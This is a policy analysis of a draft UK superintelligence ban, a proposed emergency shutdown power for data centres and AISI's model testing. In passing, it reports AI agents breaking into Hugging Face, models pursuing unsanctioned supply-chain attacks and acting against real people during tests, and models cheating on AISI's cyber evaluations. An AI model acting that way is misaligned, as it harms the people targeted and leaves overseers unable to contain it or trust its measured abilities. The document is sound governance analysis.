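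Clause 5 names four skills, which are things an AI system can do that suggest superintelligence is getting closer. Cyberattack means gaining unauthorised access to computer systems. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving people into actions that would foreseeably cause serious harm, excluding opinions and other expression that the European Convention on Human Rights protects. Financial acquisition means obtaining enough money, credit or revenue to buy infrastructure, services, staff or "other resources". High-risk technology development covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as weapons, vehicles and robots that can injure people.

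The system must be able to do these things independently. Clause 5 treats a system as independent if the people involved take part only as a formality, only supply resources or carry out the system's instructions, or otherwise lack meaningful control over the important steps. An agent that carries out an attack after being given only the name of a target would qualify, but a chatbot that answers a hacker's questions would not. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July almost certainly already had one of the four precursor skills, the cyberattack skill.

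An accelerant is a research aim that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The only one named in clause 6 is automated AI research and development, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of improving AI. The clause's examples of this work include choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, creating training data, and designing specialised chips.

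### What would be a crime

Clause 7 creates the main offence. A person commits it by intentionally doing something designed to develop a superintelligence or help develop one, or by acting with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. Clause 9 forbids deploying or operating a superintelligence. Prosecutors could bring a charge under clause 9 only if the system met the definition in clause 3, which would be hard to prove.

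Prosecutors could use clause 7 without proving that anyone had built a superintelligence or come close. The clause says that activities that help to develop a superintelligence include any work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill, and any work on an accelerant. An improvement is material if an expert in testing AI would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's ability. ControlAI has largely solved the problem of applying a definition based on effects before those effects occur, by making the steps towards superintelligence criminal in themselves. As a result, the crime depends much less on the definition of superintelligence than on how broadly the four precursor skills are defined.

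The draft also rules out several defences to the intentional offence: that the work was meant to do good, that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that it was a by-product of other research. These exclusions are aimed at the AI companies, whose own safety frameworks are voluntary codes.

Recklessness would be the more likely charge, because few companies will admit that they are trying to build something that could overpower the British state. Under clause 8, there must have been a substantial risk that the work could develop a superintelligence or help to develop one. The person must also have either failed to consider that risk properly or gone ahead in spite of it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. This test also covers a developer who never thought about the risk, whereas recklessness in most English offences requires that the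 defendant actually saw it.

Two rules would help the prosecution. The law would presume a substantial risk wherever the work resulted in, or was materially connected with, a material improvement in a precursor skill. If a developer broke the safety rules made under clause 13 and the breach was connected with the risk, the developer would count as reckless unless there was evidence to the contrary.

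Clause 13 requires the Home Secretary to make those rules. Developers would have to filter out training data that teaches the precursor skills and make sure that training does not reward a model for using them. They would also have to watch for other abilities that carry over to those skills. Programming is one example, since a model that learns to write and repair software also learns much of what it needs to break into software.

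Suppose a developer in Cambridge skips a required data filter to save time, and its next model is markedly better at breaking into networks. The improvement creates the presumption of substantial risk, and the missing filter counts as evidence of recklessness. Unless the developer can produce evidence in its favour, it has committed the main offence, even though nobody has claimed that its model is or could become superintelligent.

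For a developer that had followed all the rules, the presumption would still apply if its model had improved, as frontier developers' models usually do at programming with each generation. But the prosecution would also have to show that a reasonable developer would have stopped. The court would consider any extra precautions, whether the danger was foreseeable and whether the developer had ignored warnings or test results. It would disregard precautions for managing a superintelligence after it was built, because the bill aims to prevent anyone from building one.

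The draft expressly allows contrary evidence on the broken safety rules, but it does not state whether a defendant could rebut the presumption of substantial risk. Judges would probably allow a rebuttal because a conviction could mean life in prison. ControlAI should still have stated this in the clause.

Before issuing safety rules, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament a "precautionary assessment" explaining which dangers the rules addressed, how each precaution would reduce them, and why the rules went no further than necessary. The government would review this assessment at least every six months, and the burden on each developer would have to be proportionate to the risk of its work. These provisions are the drafters' main answer to the criticism that the bill would stifle ordinary AI development, but they apply only to the rules under clause 13 and do not narrow the offence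 in clause 7.

### What a £20 billion company could pay

An individual who commits the main offence, deploys a superintelligence or works on an accelerant could go to prison for life. The court could fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous business year, whichever is greater. The Online Safety Act 2023 uses the same two figures. If the company continues the offence, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

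For a company with an annual turnover of £20 billion, 10% is £2 billion, which is more than £18 million and so sets the maximum. The company's average daily turnover is about £54.8 million, and 5% of that is £2.7 million. If it carried on for another 30 days, it could owe a further £82 million, and after a full year a further £1 billion. The £18 million would be the maximum only for companies with a turnover below £180 million, such as a well-funded start-up with hardly any sales.

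The draft does not specify whose turnover counts when a company belongs to a larger group. Google DeepMind, based in London, earns far less than its American parent, Alphabet. If a court convicted only DeepMind, the fine might depend on its own smaller turnover. The draft applies to anyone who directs or materially influences work in the United Kingdom, so prosecutors could try to convict Alphabet too, but they would need to prove a second case.

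For some companies, losing equipment might matter more than the money. After a conviction, the court must order the forfeiture of anything relevant to the offence that was used to develop the superintelligence or resulted from that work. This includes the trained model, data, software and hardware. The court must then have everything destroyed except what is needed as evidence. The draft makes no exception for equipment owned by somebody else. Most developers rent at least some of their chips, so a data centre's owner could lose chips because of a tenant's crime.

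Under clause 22, anyone who is partly responsible for a company's offence or takes part in it, including an employee, would also be guilty of it. To avoid conviction, an employee would have to prove that they did not intend to take part in prohibited work, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Judges would consider seniority when sentencing, so a junior engineer would probably receive a lighter sentence than a chief executive.

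### AI agents that run their own research

The ban on accelerants would affect the leading developers most immediately, because they are already automating parts of their research. Clause 14 makes it a crime to work intentionally on automated AI research, but only if the AI acts with "material autonomy". Under clause 6, an AI does so if it decides, or materially influences, the aims, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and no human being has specified or approved those choices before each material stage.

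Suppose a developer in London asks a group of AI agents to find a cheaper way to train its next model. The agents propose 40 experiments, choose ten and run them. Overnight, they analyse the results, drop seven of the ideas and design a second round of experiments based on the other three. The second round is under way by morning. A researcher approved the original ten experiments but was asleep when the agents planned the second round.

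The agents clearly influenced the methods, so the developer meets the first condition. The second depends on whether the new round was a separate "material stage", a term the draft does not define. If it was, the developer has probably committed the offence, because no one approved the round in advance. If the software had waited for the researcher to read and approve the new plan, the agents would not have had material autonomy, even if they had done the same work.

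Anthropic reports that Claude did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August, under human supervision. A model that does that much will usually influence the methods, so the first condition is probably met in many cases. But "supervision" could mean that a scientist approved every plan beforehand, which the bill would permit, or that one checked the results the following day, which it would ban. The same problem arises at OpenAI. A researcher who directs nearly six working days of AI labour every day, as the company's figures suggest, can hardly approve every important decision in advance, unless the agents make very few of them.

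Companies could also fairly easily obey the letter of this law while evading its purpose. Under clause 5, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" does not count, but that rule applies only to skills. The test in clause 6 is only whether a person specified or approved the agents' choices. A company could pay someone to click "approve" every few minutes, and its agents would legally lack material autonomy. Copying the words from clause 5 into clause 6 would close this gap.

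Even with that change, the test would depend on whether the research was approved, not on how fast it moved. The AI Security Institute told Burnham that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", because AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, The Straits Times reported. A company whose scientists carefully approved each stage could still go through several generations of models quickly. Requiring approval would slow the company somewhat and allow a person to stop the work, which is useful but much weaker than the word "ban" suggests.

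### Cyber-defence and ordinary research

The four precursor skills cover a good deal of legitimate work. Companies hire specialists to break into their networks and find weaknesses before criminals do, and AI can now do much of this work. A security firm that trained an AI to do it alone would be improving the AI's ability to gain access to computer systems.

The firm could argue that access its clients had agreed to was not "unauthorised", but the draft refers to what a system can do, and a system that can break into a client's network can usually break into a stranger's. Keeping a human tester in charge might not help either if the system could work without one. A tool that only finds and repairs faults in software would be legally safer, since it does not gain access to anything.

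The draft gives the Home Secretary no power to license such work. The ban and the rules on precursors also bind the Crown, so the state is not exempt. Britain's intelligence services and armed forces would therefore have to stop improving AI systems that can independently attack enemy networks or design weapons. Some supporters of a ban may want that, but others, including some of the 15 former ministers who signed the September letter, may not have realised that they were asking for it.

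This weakness is serious, given that Burnham said Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Defenders need tools roughly as good as the attackers', and criminals abroad will not obey a British statute. A licence for approved security work, with AISI or another public body checking who receives the tools, would remove most of the problem while keeping the offence in the bill.

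The rule on acquiring money is even wider. A bank's trading software and an AI agent that runs an online shop can both earn revenue with very little human direction, and that revenue can buy "other resources". On a plain reading, making either meaningfully better at its job would count as helping to develop a superintelligence. A court would resist such an absurd result, perhaps by requiring that the work really lead towards a superintelligence, but an engineer should not have to rely on a judge to reject the plain meaning of a criminal law.

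University researchers would face a similar problem with accelerants. A doctoral student who let an AI agent design and test improvements to a program that reads cancer scans would be automating AI research. Clause 6 sets no minimum size, so the student would in principle be breaking the same law as a company training the world's most powerful model. The older practice of having software try thousands of settings for a model would probably be legal, because the researcher decides in advance which settings it may try. A student who knew about the law could comply by approving each stage of the agent's work.

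Sobel had said in LabourList that he wanted a law narrow enough to exclude specialised AI, but ControlAI's draft does not achieve this. The simplest remedy would be to apply clauses 7 and 14 only to developers using more than a certain amount of compute, or to systems above a set level of skill. The draft already lets the Home Secretary set thresholds for material improvement in rules made under clause 13, but only as evidence, not as firm limits. Any threshold would become out of date as developers learned to do more with less compute, but one that ministers had to revise every year would be better than none.

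### Errors in the draft

Several clauses refer to the wrong part of the bill. Clause 20, for example, sets the fine for an offence under clause 13(7), but 13(7) only requires the Home Secretary to review the precautionary assessment. The offence of ignoring the safety rules is in 13(9). If Parliament passed the draft as it stands, a developer could be guilty of that offence and face no stated penalty.

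Clause 6 contains incorrect cross-references because the instruction to name automated research as an accelerant, which should be its own subsection, appears within the definition as paragraph (c) of subsection (1). Each later subsection is therefore numbered one lower than it should be. The test of material autonomy refers to subsection (3), which is the test itself, instead of subsection (2), which defines automated research. Subsection (5) also refers to itself when it requires Parliament to approve regulations made under "subsection (5)". Elsewhere, clause 18 cites clause 14(1), although clause 14 has no subsections, and clause 34 cites clause 36 for the meaning of "reporting period", which is defined in clause 35.

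Judges can correct a slip when the intended meaning is obvious, and a Commons committee could fix all of these quickly. The protection for whistleblowers needs more attention. Clause 24 gives them immunity from prosecution "under this Part", but that is Part 4, on enforcement, and the main offences are in Parts 2 and 3. An engineer who reported an employer's illegal research would be immune from prosecution for hiding records but could still face a life sentence for the research. Clause 23 would separately reduce the liability of people who help investigators, so the engineer would have some protection.

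The law would come into force three months after Royal Assent, the final step that turns a bill into law, but ministers would have six months to set up the schemes for whistleblowers and for companies that report their own accidents. For up to three months, the offences would be in force without any safe way to report them. Clause 9 also makes no exception for government scientists who run a superintelligence to test it, even though clause 25 lets inspectors operate any AI system they are investigating.

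Government lawyers have not checked ControlAI's draft as they would a minister's bill, and errors are common at this stage. The breadth of the offences is a more serious problem, and correcting every number would not fix it.

### The duty to seek an agreement

One of the three purposes in clause 1 is to secure "demonstrable progress towards an international agreement" that prohibits superintelligence and restricts its precursors. Clause 32 requires the Home Secretary to try to obtain such an agreement. Clause 33 requires ministers to host or co-host at least one international meeting at ministerial level every six months. Ministers would have to involve the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Home Secretary would decide whether to invite anyone else, including China.

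No British law can make other countries sign a treaty, so the bill could realistically secure only effort and openness from the government. The Home Secretary would publish a report every year on the steps taken. The first report would also set out Britain's negotiating aims and assess which international bodies might be suitable for the talks. Parliament would then have something specific to hold ministers to, which it lacks when they promise only to work with allies. The choice of the Home Secretary is a little odd, since the Foreign Office normally negotiates treaties and the technology department is responsible for AI.

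The domestic ban would not depend on the treaty and would begin after three months even if no other country had agreed to follow. It would apply only to work with a substantial part in the United Kingdom, so a developer could do the same work abroad. The draft contains no end date or conditions for lifting the ban, which would last until Parliament repealed it. In this respect, the bill goes further than some of the people Sobel cites. He quotes Geoffrey Irving, until recently AISI's chief scientist, as saying that the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI "yet", which suggests a moratorium.

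Sobel concedes that his bill may not by itself produce an international agreement, but he argues that it would compel the government to face the danger, and that delaying talks increases the risk of losing control. This is a sensible defence of a bill with little chance of passing, but it would also justify a much shorter bill. Clauses 32 to 35, which cover negotiation and reporting, could be a separate law without any of the disputed offences.

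### The government's answer and the second reading

The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers would not support it but were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. A week later, Stan reported the government's view that the bill was "not the right approach". Neither statement identifies a clause that ministers object to. Ministers might think the offences are too broad, believe existing powers are enough, or not want to drive AI companies out of Britain, and each reason would call for a different reply. The register of compute users and the power to inspect laboratories would both count as narrower national security measures, but the government has not committed to either.

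The Commons set the second reading for Friday 13 November. Sobel's bill had no priority that day, because priority goes to the MPs who win a ballot at the start of each session. Parallel Parliament notes that often only those MPs' bills have a chance to progress. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed four other private members' bills first on the agenda, on housing and planning, cancer, health in coastal communities, and gambling.

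Debate on these Fridays normally ends at 2.30 pm. The House then goes through the titles of the remaining bills, and a single MP can stop one from advancing without debate by shouting "Object". On 4 July 2025, MPs did this to a series of bills, and each received a new date (Parallel Parliament, *Friday 4th July 2025*, 2025). It is unclear whether the same happened to Sobel's bill on 13 November, but with no government support and at least four bills ahead of it, a debate was very unlikely.

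Less than three weeks later, Burnham adopted much of Sobel's argument when he warned MPs about AI that improves itself. Clause 14 would make it a crime to research such AI in Britain without human approval at each stage. Burnham instead asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in testing their models, according to 10 Downing Street.

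## Emergency shutdown powers and the reach of British law

By early June 2026, three months before he introduced his own bill, Sobel had tried to add a narrower power to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. That bill updates 2018 regulations that protect the computer systems behind services such as electricity, water and the NHS, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*. His amendment, new clause 12, would have let ministers shut down a data centre or an AI system in an emergency. Newspapers called it a "kill switch".

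### What counts as an emergency

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have allowed, but not required, the government to make regulations giving the Secretary of State, a senior Cabinet minister, the power to order a shutdown. The minister could then use the power on reasonable grounds to believe that a computer system protected by the bill had been compromised, that an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, a significant weakening of national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

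The shutdown power would apply whether or not the AI acted by itself. If criminals used a model in a Slough data centre to cut off the electricity in Leeds, the minister could switch off the model. The amendment therefore avoids a difficulty in Sobel's later bill, that of separating what a system can do from what its users do with it.

Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, said the power would also help if someone was developing superintelligence on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The text does little to support this claim. An AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if a substantial number of people in the UK, or the operators of essential services, can use it, which excludes models that a laboratory is still training or testing. The compromise must also have already happened, so a minister could not stop a training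 run merely because it looked dangerous.

ControlAI also claims that the amendment defines superintelligence, perhaps for the first time in any law. The definition it quotes appears only in a list of subjects for a report that ministers would give Parliament every six months, and no shutdown would depend on those subjects.

### The order, the court and the restart

The minister could act without asking a judge or Parliament first. Within seven days, the minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons and try to arrange a debate in each House.

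Data centres that train or run AI would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Breaking these rules would be an offence. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator had committed this offence or was about to, the minister could close the premises, turn off the systems or take any other action needed to control the risk. This is the only way the amendment could affect a data centre used only for training.

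The text requires written notice only after the action, "as soon as reasonably practicable", although Computer Weekly reported that operators would receive "as much notice as possible". The notice must include reasons and a reminder that the operator may go to the High Court. The court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones, or order compensation.

These safeguards apply only when the minister acts against an operator suspected of breaking the rules. An operator that obeys an ordinary shutdown order has no right to appeal under the amendment and no right to compensation. It would have to rely on judicial review, the general procedure for challenging ministers' decisions in court. This seems wrong, because an operator that obeyed has a better claim to compensation than one suspected of breaking the rules.

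Before a data centre could reopen, it would have to report the incident and take measures to prevent another. The amendment leaves the regulations to settle who approves the restart and how long that may take. A long closure could do a lot of damage, since most data centres have many customers unconnected to the AI in question. Sobel himself quoted the government's view that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity", according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Closing one could cut off a hospital's records or stop a bank's payments, causing the kind of disruption the power was meant to prevent. The minister could order only the AI system to be shut down, but the amendment does not require the minister to try that first.

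### Why the government refused

Eleven MPs signed Sobel's amendment, including seven Labour members, among them John McDonnell and Dawn Butler. The other four were the Conservatives George Freeman, a former science minister, and Sir Desmond Swayne, along with Ben Lake and Iqbal Mohamed. The Commons debated it on 16 June with dozens of other proposals. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs voted on three amendments that day and rejected one, which asked for a strategy on Britain's reliance on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77. Sobel's clause was not added to the bill either.

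Lord Clement-Jones revived the idea in the Lords at the start of September, after the attack on Hugging Face, and proposed much the same powers as Sobel had. He called them a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Peers were considering the bill in Grand Committee, where members do not vote, so an amendment that the government opposes cannot pass.

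The government opposed it. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere (Mondaq, 2026).

Neither reason is very convincing. Clement-Jones had asked for power over a particular data centre or system in an emergency, and nobody had proposed turning off AI in general. A British order would not stop misuse abroad, but the rest of the bill does not stop foreign hackers either, and ministers still think it worth passing. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were also exploring powers of their own to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. They would have no use for such powers if blocking access were pointless.

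*Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, a November TechRadar article by an executive at the data company ThoughtSpot, makes a better objection. Large organisations run thousands of models and agents, linked through many suppliers, so no single switch can stop them all. The article argues that companies should instead know which passwords and network connections each agent can use, and be able to withdraw them one at a time. It adds that no shutdown power would have prevented this year's incidents at Anthropic, which began when someone misconfigured a test.

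That is probably right about prevention, but Clement-Jones wanted to be able to end an attack that had already started. A harder problem for him is that a minister cannot shut down an attack nobody knows about. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days before anyone noticed, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

### What went into the bill instead

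The government's own proposals deal mostly with investigating incidents after they happen. In October it announced plans to change the law and set up a new incident response system, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She feared that any duty to report incidents would fall on victims, such as an electricity company, rather than the AI's developer, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

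On 19 October ministers tabled an amendment to help the government understand how AI-related security incidents occur and stop them recurring. Detailed regulations and a consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Commentators disagree about how much the new clause does. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. On her reading, if an energy company used a model, the model's developer could come under the law as a critical supplier. Miller, in *Cyber security*, described a narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He works for HelmGuard, which monitors its own AI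 agents, and complained that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all.

Both could be right, because a power to demand information can extend to foreign companies and still apply only after something has gone wrong. When MPs debated the bill again later in the autumn, Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of an incident the clause would cover. He said he might have to write to her, so the government may not have had a clear picture of such an incident.

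Lord Tarassenko had proposed putting AISI's powers into law, and Lord Birt had proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience because the bill covers only 12 sectors. The government rejected a single regulator. The bill had still not become law on 30 November, when Burnham promised to pass it. At the start of December, ministers were therefore likely to gain some power to investigate AI incidents, but none of the shutdown powers that Sobel and Clement-Jones had asked for.

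### What Britain could actually switch off

A trained model is a set of computer files, so a company that runs one in London can also run identical copies in Virginia or Singapore and serve British users from there over the internet. A British shutdown order would stop the computers in London but leave the other copies running. If an agent running in Virginia were attacking a British hospital, closing a British data centre would not stop it. Britain could stop an attack run from British machines without other countries' agreement, so the lawyers writing for Mondaq slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that a kill switch can work only with international agreement on when and how to use it.

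Such cases are likely to be a small part of the problem, because most AI computing is outside Britain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a worldwide survey published in 2025 by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power it covered and China about 15%. Britain and all other countries shared the remaining 10%. These figures are rough, because the survey covered only a minority of the world's capacity and companies have built a great deal since, but more exact figures would hardly change the conclusion.

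Sobel told the Commons that London is Europe's largest data-centre market, but that data centres built for AI are only one of four types. American companies own much of the infrastructure there. Onwurah, citing the competition regulator, said in the same debate that Amazon and Microsoft hold between 70% and 80% of the public cloud market.

Britain matters much more for its researchers. Google DeepMind's London staff develop the Gemini models with colleagues in the United States, and OpenAI and Anthropic also employ researchers in London. In its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini model, Google said it trained the largest version across several data centres but did not say where they were. A researcher in London can design a model and start training it on chips thousands of miles away.

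Sobel's two proposals would therefore affect DeepMind differently. A shutdown order would affect only machines in Britain, so it might not interrupt DeepMind's training. His superintelligence bill would apply to people who direct the work from Britain, wherever the chips are. Smith wrote that the UK has no general-purpose AI developer of its own, which is true only if DeepMind counts as American because Alphabet owns it. DeepMind's London staff would still be subject to British criminal law, although Alphabet's managers in California can give the staff's projects to someone else.

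### Would a ban just move the work?

The main practical objection to a British ban is that Alphabet could move the research to the United States, where it already has researchers and enormous data centres. If Parliament made some of DeepMind's research a crime punishable by life imprisonment, Alphabet could keep its London office open, transfer the forbidden projects to California and offer the people working on them jobs there. The research would go on at nearly the same speed, and Britain would be no safer from the result.

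Britain would also lose highly paid jobs, the taxes on them, and the new companies that former DeepMind staff would have founded. AISI would find it harder to recruit experts, and ministers would have fewer people nearby who could warn them of what was coming. A country that had lost its frontier researchers might also have less influence in talks about controlling AI.

The investment at stake is large but hard to measure. In September 2025, the government announced that American technology companies had promised to invest about £31 billion in Britain, much of it in data centres. The figure helps explain why ministers are nervous, but it is not an estimate of what a ban would cost, because many of those data centres would serve ordinary businesses whether or not DeepMind's most advanced research stayed in London.

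Smith also raises the risk of losing access to foreign models. In October someone used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs 70% of websites, and British cyber defenders need such tools too. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. She blames regulation for the delayed and withheld releases.

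But Britain had no AI statute, so something else must explain its 7%. The EU has a comprehensive AI law, and its figure was only four percentage points higher. The research also covers product releases, and companies may choose where to put their laboratories for different reasons.

How much work would leave is uncertain. Many researchers have families and would rather not move, and DeepMind stayed in London after Google bought it in 2014. But the bill would forbid particular projects, and a company with teams on both sides of the Atlantic can move a project without moving many people. The objection seems correct about the most advanced research but exaggerated about investment as a whole.

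### The case for acting anyway

Supporters of a ban have three main replies. The first is that a state should control what happens on its own soil, whatever others do. Miotti said Britain was "not truly sovereign on AI" if it could not "pull the plug". Des Browne, a former defence secretary, made a similar case in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the defence think tank RUSI. He pointed out that AISI tests models only with the companies' consent and could not protect Britain if anyone built a superintelligence. He accepted that Britain could not solve the problem alone, so he wanted it to prohibit development at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere.

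The evidence about where AI work happens is most relevant to this reply, and it supports a ban better than a kill switch. Parliament could forbid the important frontier research done in London, but Britain has comparatively few of the machines that a minister might need to switch off.

Neither measure would make Britain less dependent on foreign AI. Onwurah reminded MPs in June that the American government had recently withdrawn foreigners' access to Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. Narayan, the AI minister, warned in October that if the state could not control the technologies the country depends on, its people could not either. His view was similar to Miotti's, although his government had rejected the kill switch a month earlier.

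Another reply is that Britain could give other countries a working example. Browne recalled that Britain's AISI was the first national body of its kind, and other governments have since joined its network. Governments do sometimes follow Britain's lead, then, at least when they give up little by doing so, as with a testing institute that relies on companies' cooperation. A ban would make them give up what they most want to build. The shutdown power might be easier to copy. Regular exercises would show how quickly an operator can turn off one AI system without cutting off a hospital, and any government with data centres could use that knowledge.

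The last reply concerns credibility in negotiations. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham wants other governments to agree that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. Britain does not require this of the developers in London, and other governments could fairly ask why. Parliament could fix this by making such checks compulsory, which would be much less likely than a ban to drive research abroad.

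A ban would be a stronger signal, but it might also weaken Britain's negotiating position, because Britain could no longer offer to give up superintelligence in return for another country's promise. There is hardly any evidence either way. Browne draws on his long experience of nuclear disarmament but gives no example of a country that banned something first and then persuaded its rivals to follow. The G20 talks in 2027 will show how far Britain gets without a law of its own, but not whether having one would have helped.

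## How the government manages the risk without a new law

Without an AI law, ministers rely on existing regulators to police the use of AI, and on the AI Security Institute to find out, with the developers' consent, what the newest models can do.

### The government's case

In September 2026 Lord Goldsmith asked what talks the government was holding on regulating superintelligence internationally. Lord Wood of Anfield replied for the Foreign Office that Britain was committed to a "context-based regulatory approach". He said existing regulators would deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and the government would take targeted action where required. He described how AISI shares information with its counterparts abroad, but did not mention any talks on regulating superintelligence.

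One argument for this approach is that AI has many different uses. The same model can help a hospital read scans and a bank decide who gets a loan. The health and financial regulators already know how to recognise harms such as a wrong diagnosis or an unfair refusal of credit. A single AI regulator would need expertise in every field, and a hospital or bank might have to satisfy two authorities about one product. Ministers expect the existing regulators to need help understanding the technology. One told the Lords that AISI's findings would inform the regulators' work, according to Westminster Brief.

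Ministers have also kept the option of a narrower law. Leong's promise to legislate "where necessary" lets the government wait until it knows which danger needs a statute, and it spares the thousands of companies that only use AI from new rules. But he did not say what would make a law necessary. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, ministers proposed a power to investigate such incidents and left developers' conduct to voluntary commitments.

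Their other argument, which Lloyd put to the Lords in January, is that a competitive AI industry makes Britain safer. The argument is fairly convincing for hacking. In April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new models could find weaknesses in computer systems, a job that once took rare expertise. A company with good AI tools can find and repair those weaknesses before hackers exploit them. The argument is a poor answer to loss of control, because a British company could lose control of an AI system just as easily as an American one.

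Regulation at the point of use also has a gap, which has widened this year. According to Inc. Russia, AISI told Burnham in November that AI companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. No sector regulator is responsible for supervising how an AI company uses AI to do research, which leaves only AISI, a body without the role of a regulator.

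### How the AI Security Institute tests a model

The government founded AISI in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. AISI is a research organisation within the technology department, and its work covers both accidents and misuse. In a 2025 letter about the institute, Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, wrote that ministers had to consider risks "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people.

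The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests closed models when their developers agree to give it access, preferably before public release. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. In December 2025 it expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind through a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intentions that courts do not normally enforce, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft. AISI needs no permission to test open-weight models, because their developers have published the files for anyone to download. In July, AISI and its American counterpart examined the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 and found it less capable at cyberattacks than the leading American closed models.

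The researchers then measure what the model can do. Their tests cover cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence over people, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The simplest tests are questions with known answers, which a computer can mark. In a harder test, the researchers give an AI agent some tools, a goal and a simulated computer network, and record how far it gets. A separate "red team" acts as an attacker and tries to talk or trick the model into breaking its safety rules. Researchers also read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, because a score alone may not show how the agent got it.

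AISI reports its findings to the developer so that faults can be fixed before many people use the model. It also informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and publishes some of the results. It has had direct access to the Prime Minister's office because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI.

After that, the company decides what to do. AISI has no statutory power to demand access to a model, inspect its training data, require repairs or delay its release. If a developer stopped cooperating, AISI could do little except tell ministers.

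AISI is nevertheless large for a body of its kind. The Associated Press reported that its American equivalent receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget. AISI's budget would therefore be about $80 million, or very roughly £60 million. In May 2024 it had a technical team of more than 30 researchers, and a budget of this size would pay for many more. AISI also funds scientists elsewhere. In February 2026 it announced grants to 60 alignment projects from a £27 million fund, to which outside partners also contribute.

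### What its tests found in 2026

AISI measures a model's skill at cyberattacks partly by the length of the tasks the model can finish without help. In December 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

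If models can manage one-hour tasks today and that length doubles every eight months, they will manage tasks of nearly three hours in a year. If it doubles every five months, they will manage tasks of more than five hours. But AISI calls its set of tasks "narrow", and a model that does well on them may still struggle in a network whose defenders are watching for it.

Longer simulations come closer to a real attack. In the spring AISI tested seven models on two purpose-built networks, where an attacker has to complete many steps in sequence. By early May two models had completed one of these attacks from start to finish, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to do so. In 2023 the best models succeeded at fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

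Other tests check what a model will do without being asked. On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack targets organisations by tampering with something they trust, such as shared software.

A simulation cannot show how often a model would do the same in ordinary use. The result is still worrying because the stronger model was worse at following instructions on this test, when stronger models ought to be better at it.

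AISI has also had an accident. By late September it had disclosed that AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber test. In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack during the test, and described changes to its own security, with more still to do. AISI deserves credit for publishing this. But the government's own specialists in dangerous AI failed to keep a model inside a test, so it is harder to assume that an ordinary company would succeed.

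Other findings cast doubt on the measurements. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Models cheated by reaching a goal through a route the test was not meant to allow, which can make them look more skilled than they are. Standard tests also limit how much compute an agent may use, and AISI found that raising the limit changed the results, so a test with a low limit can underestimate what a model can do.

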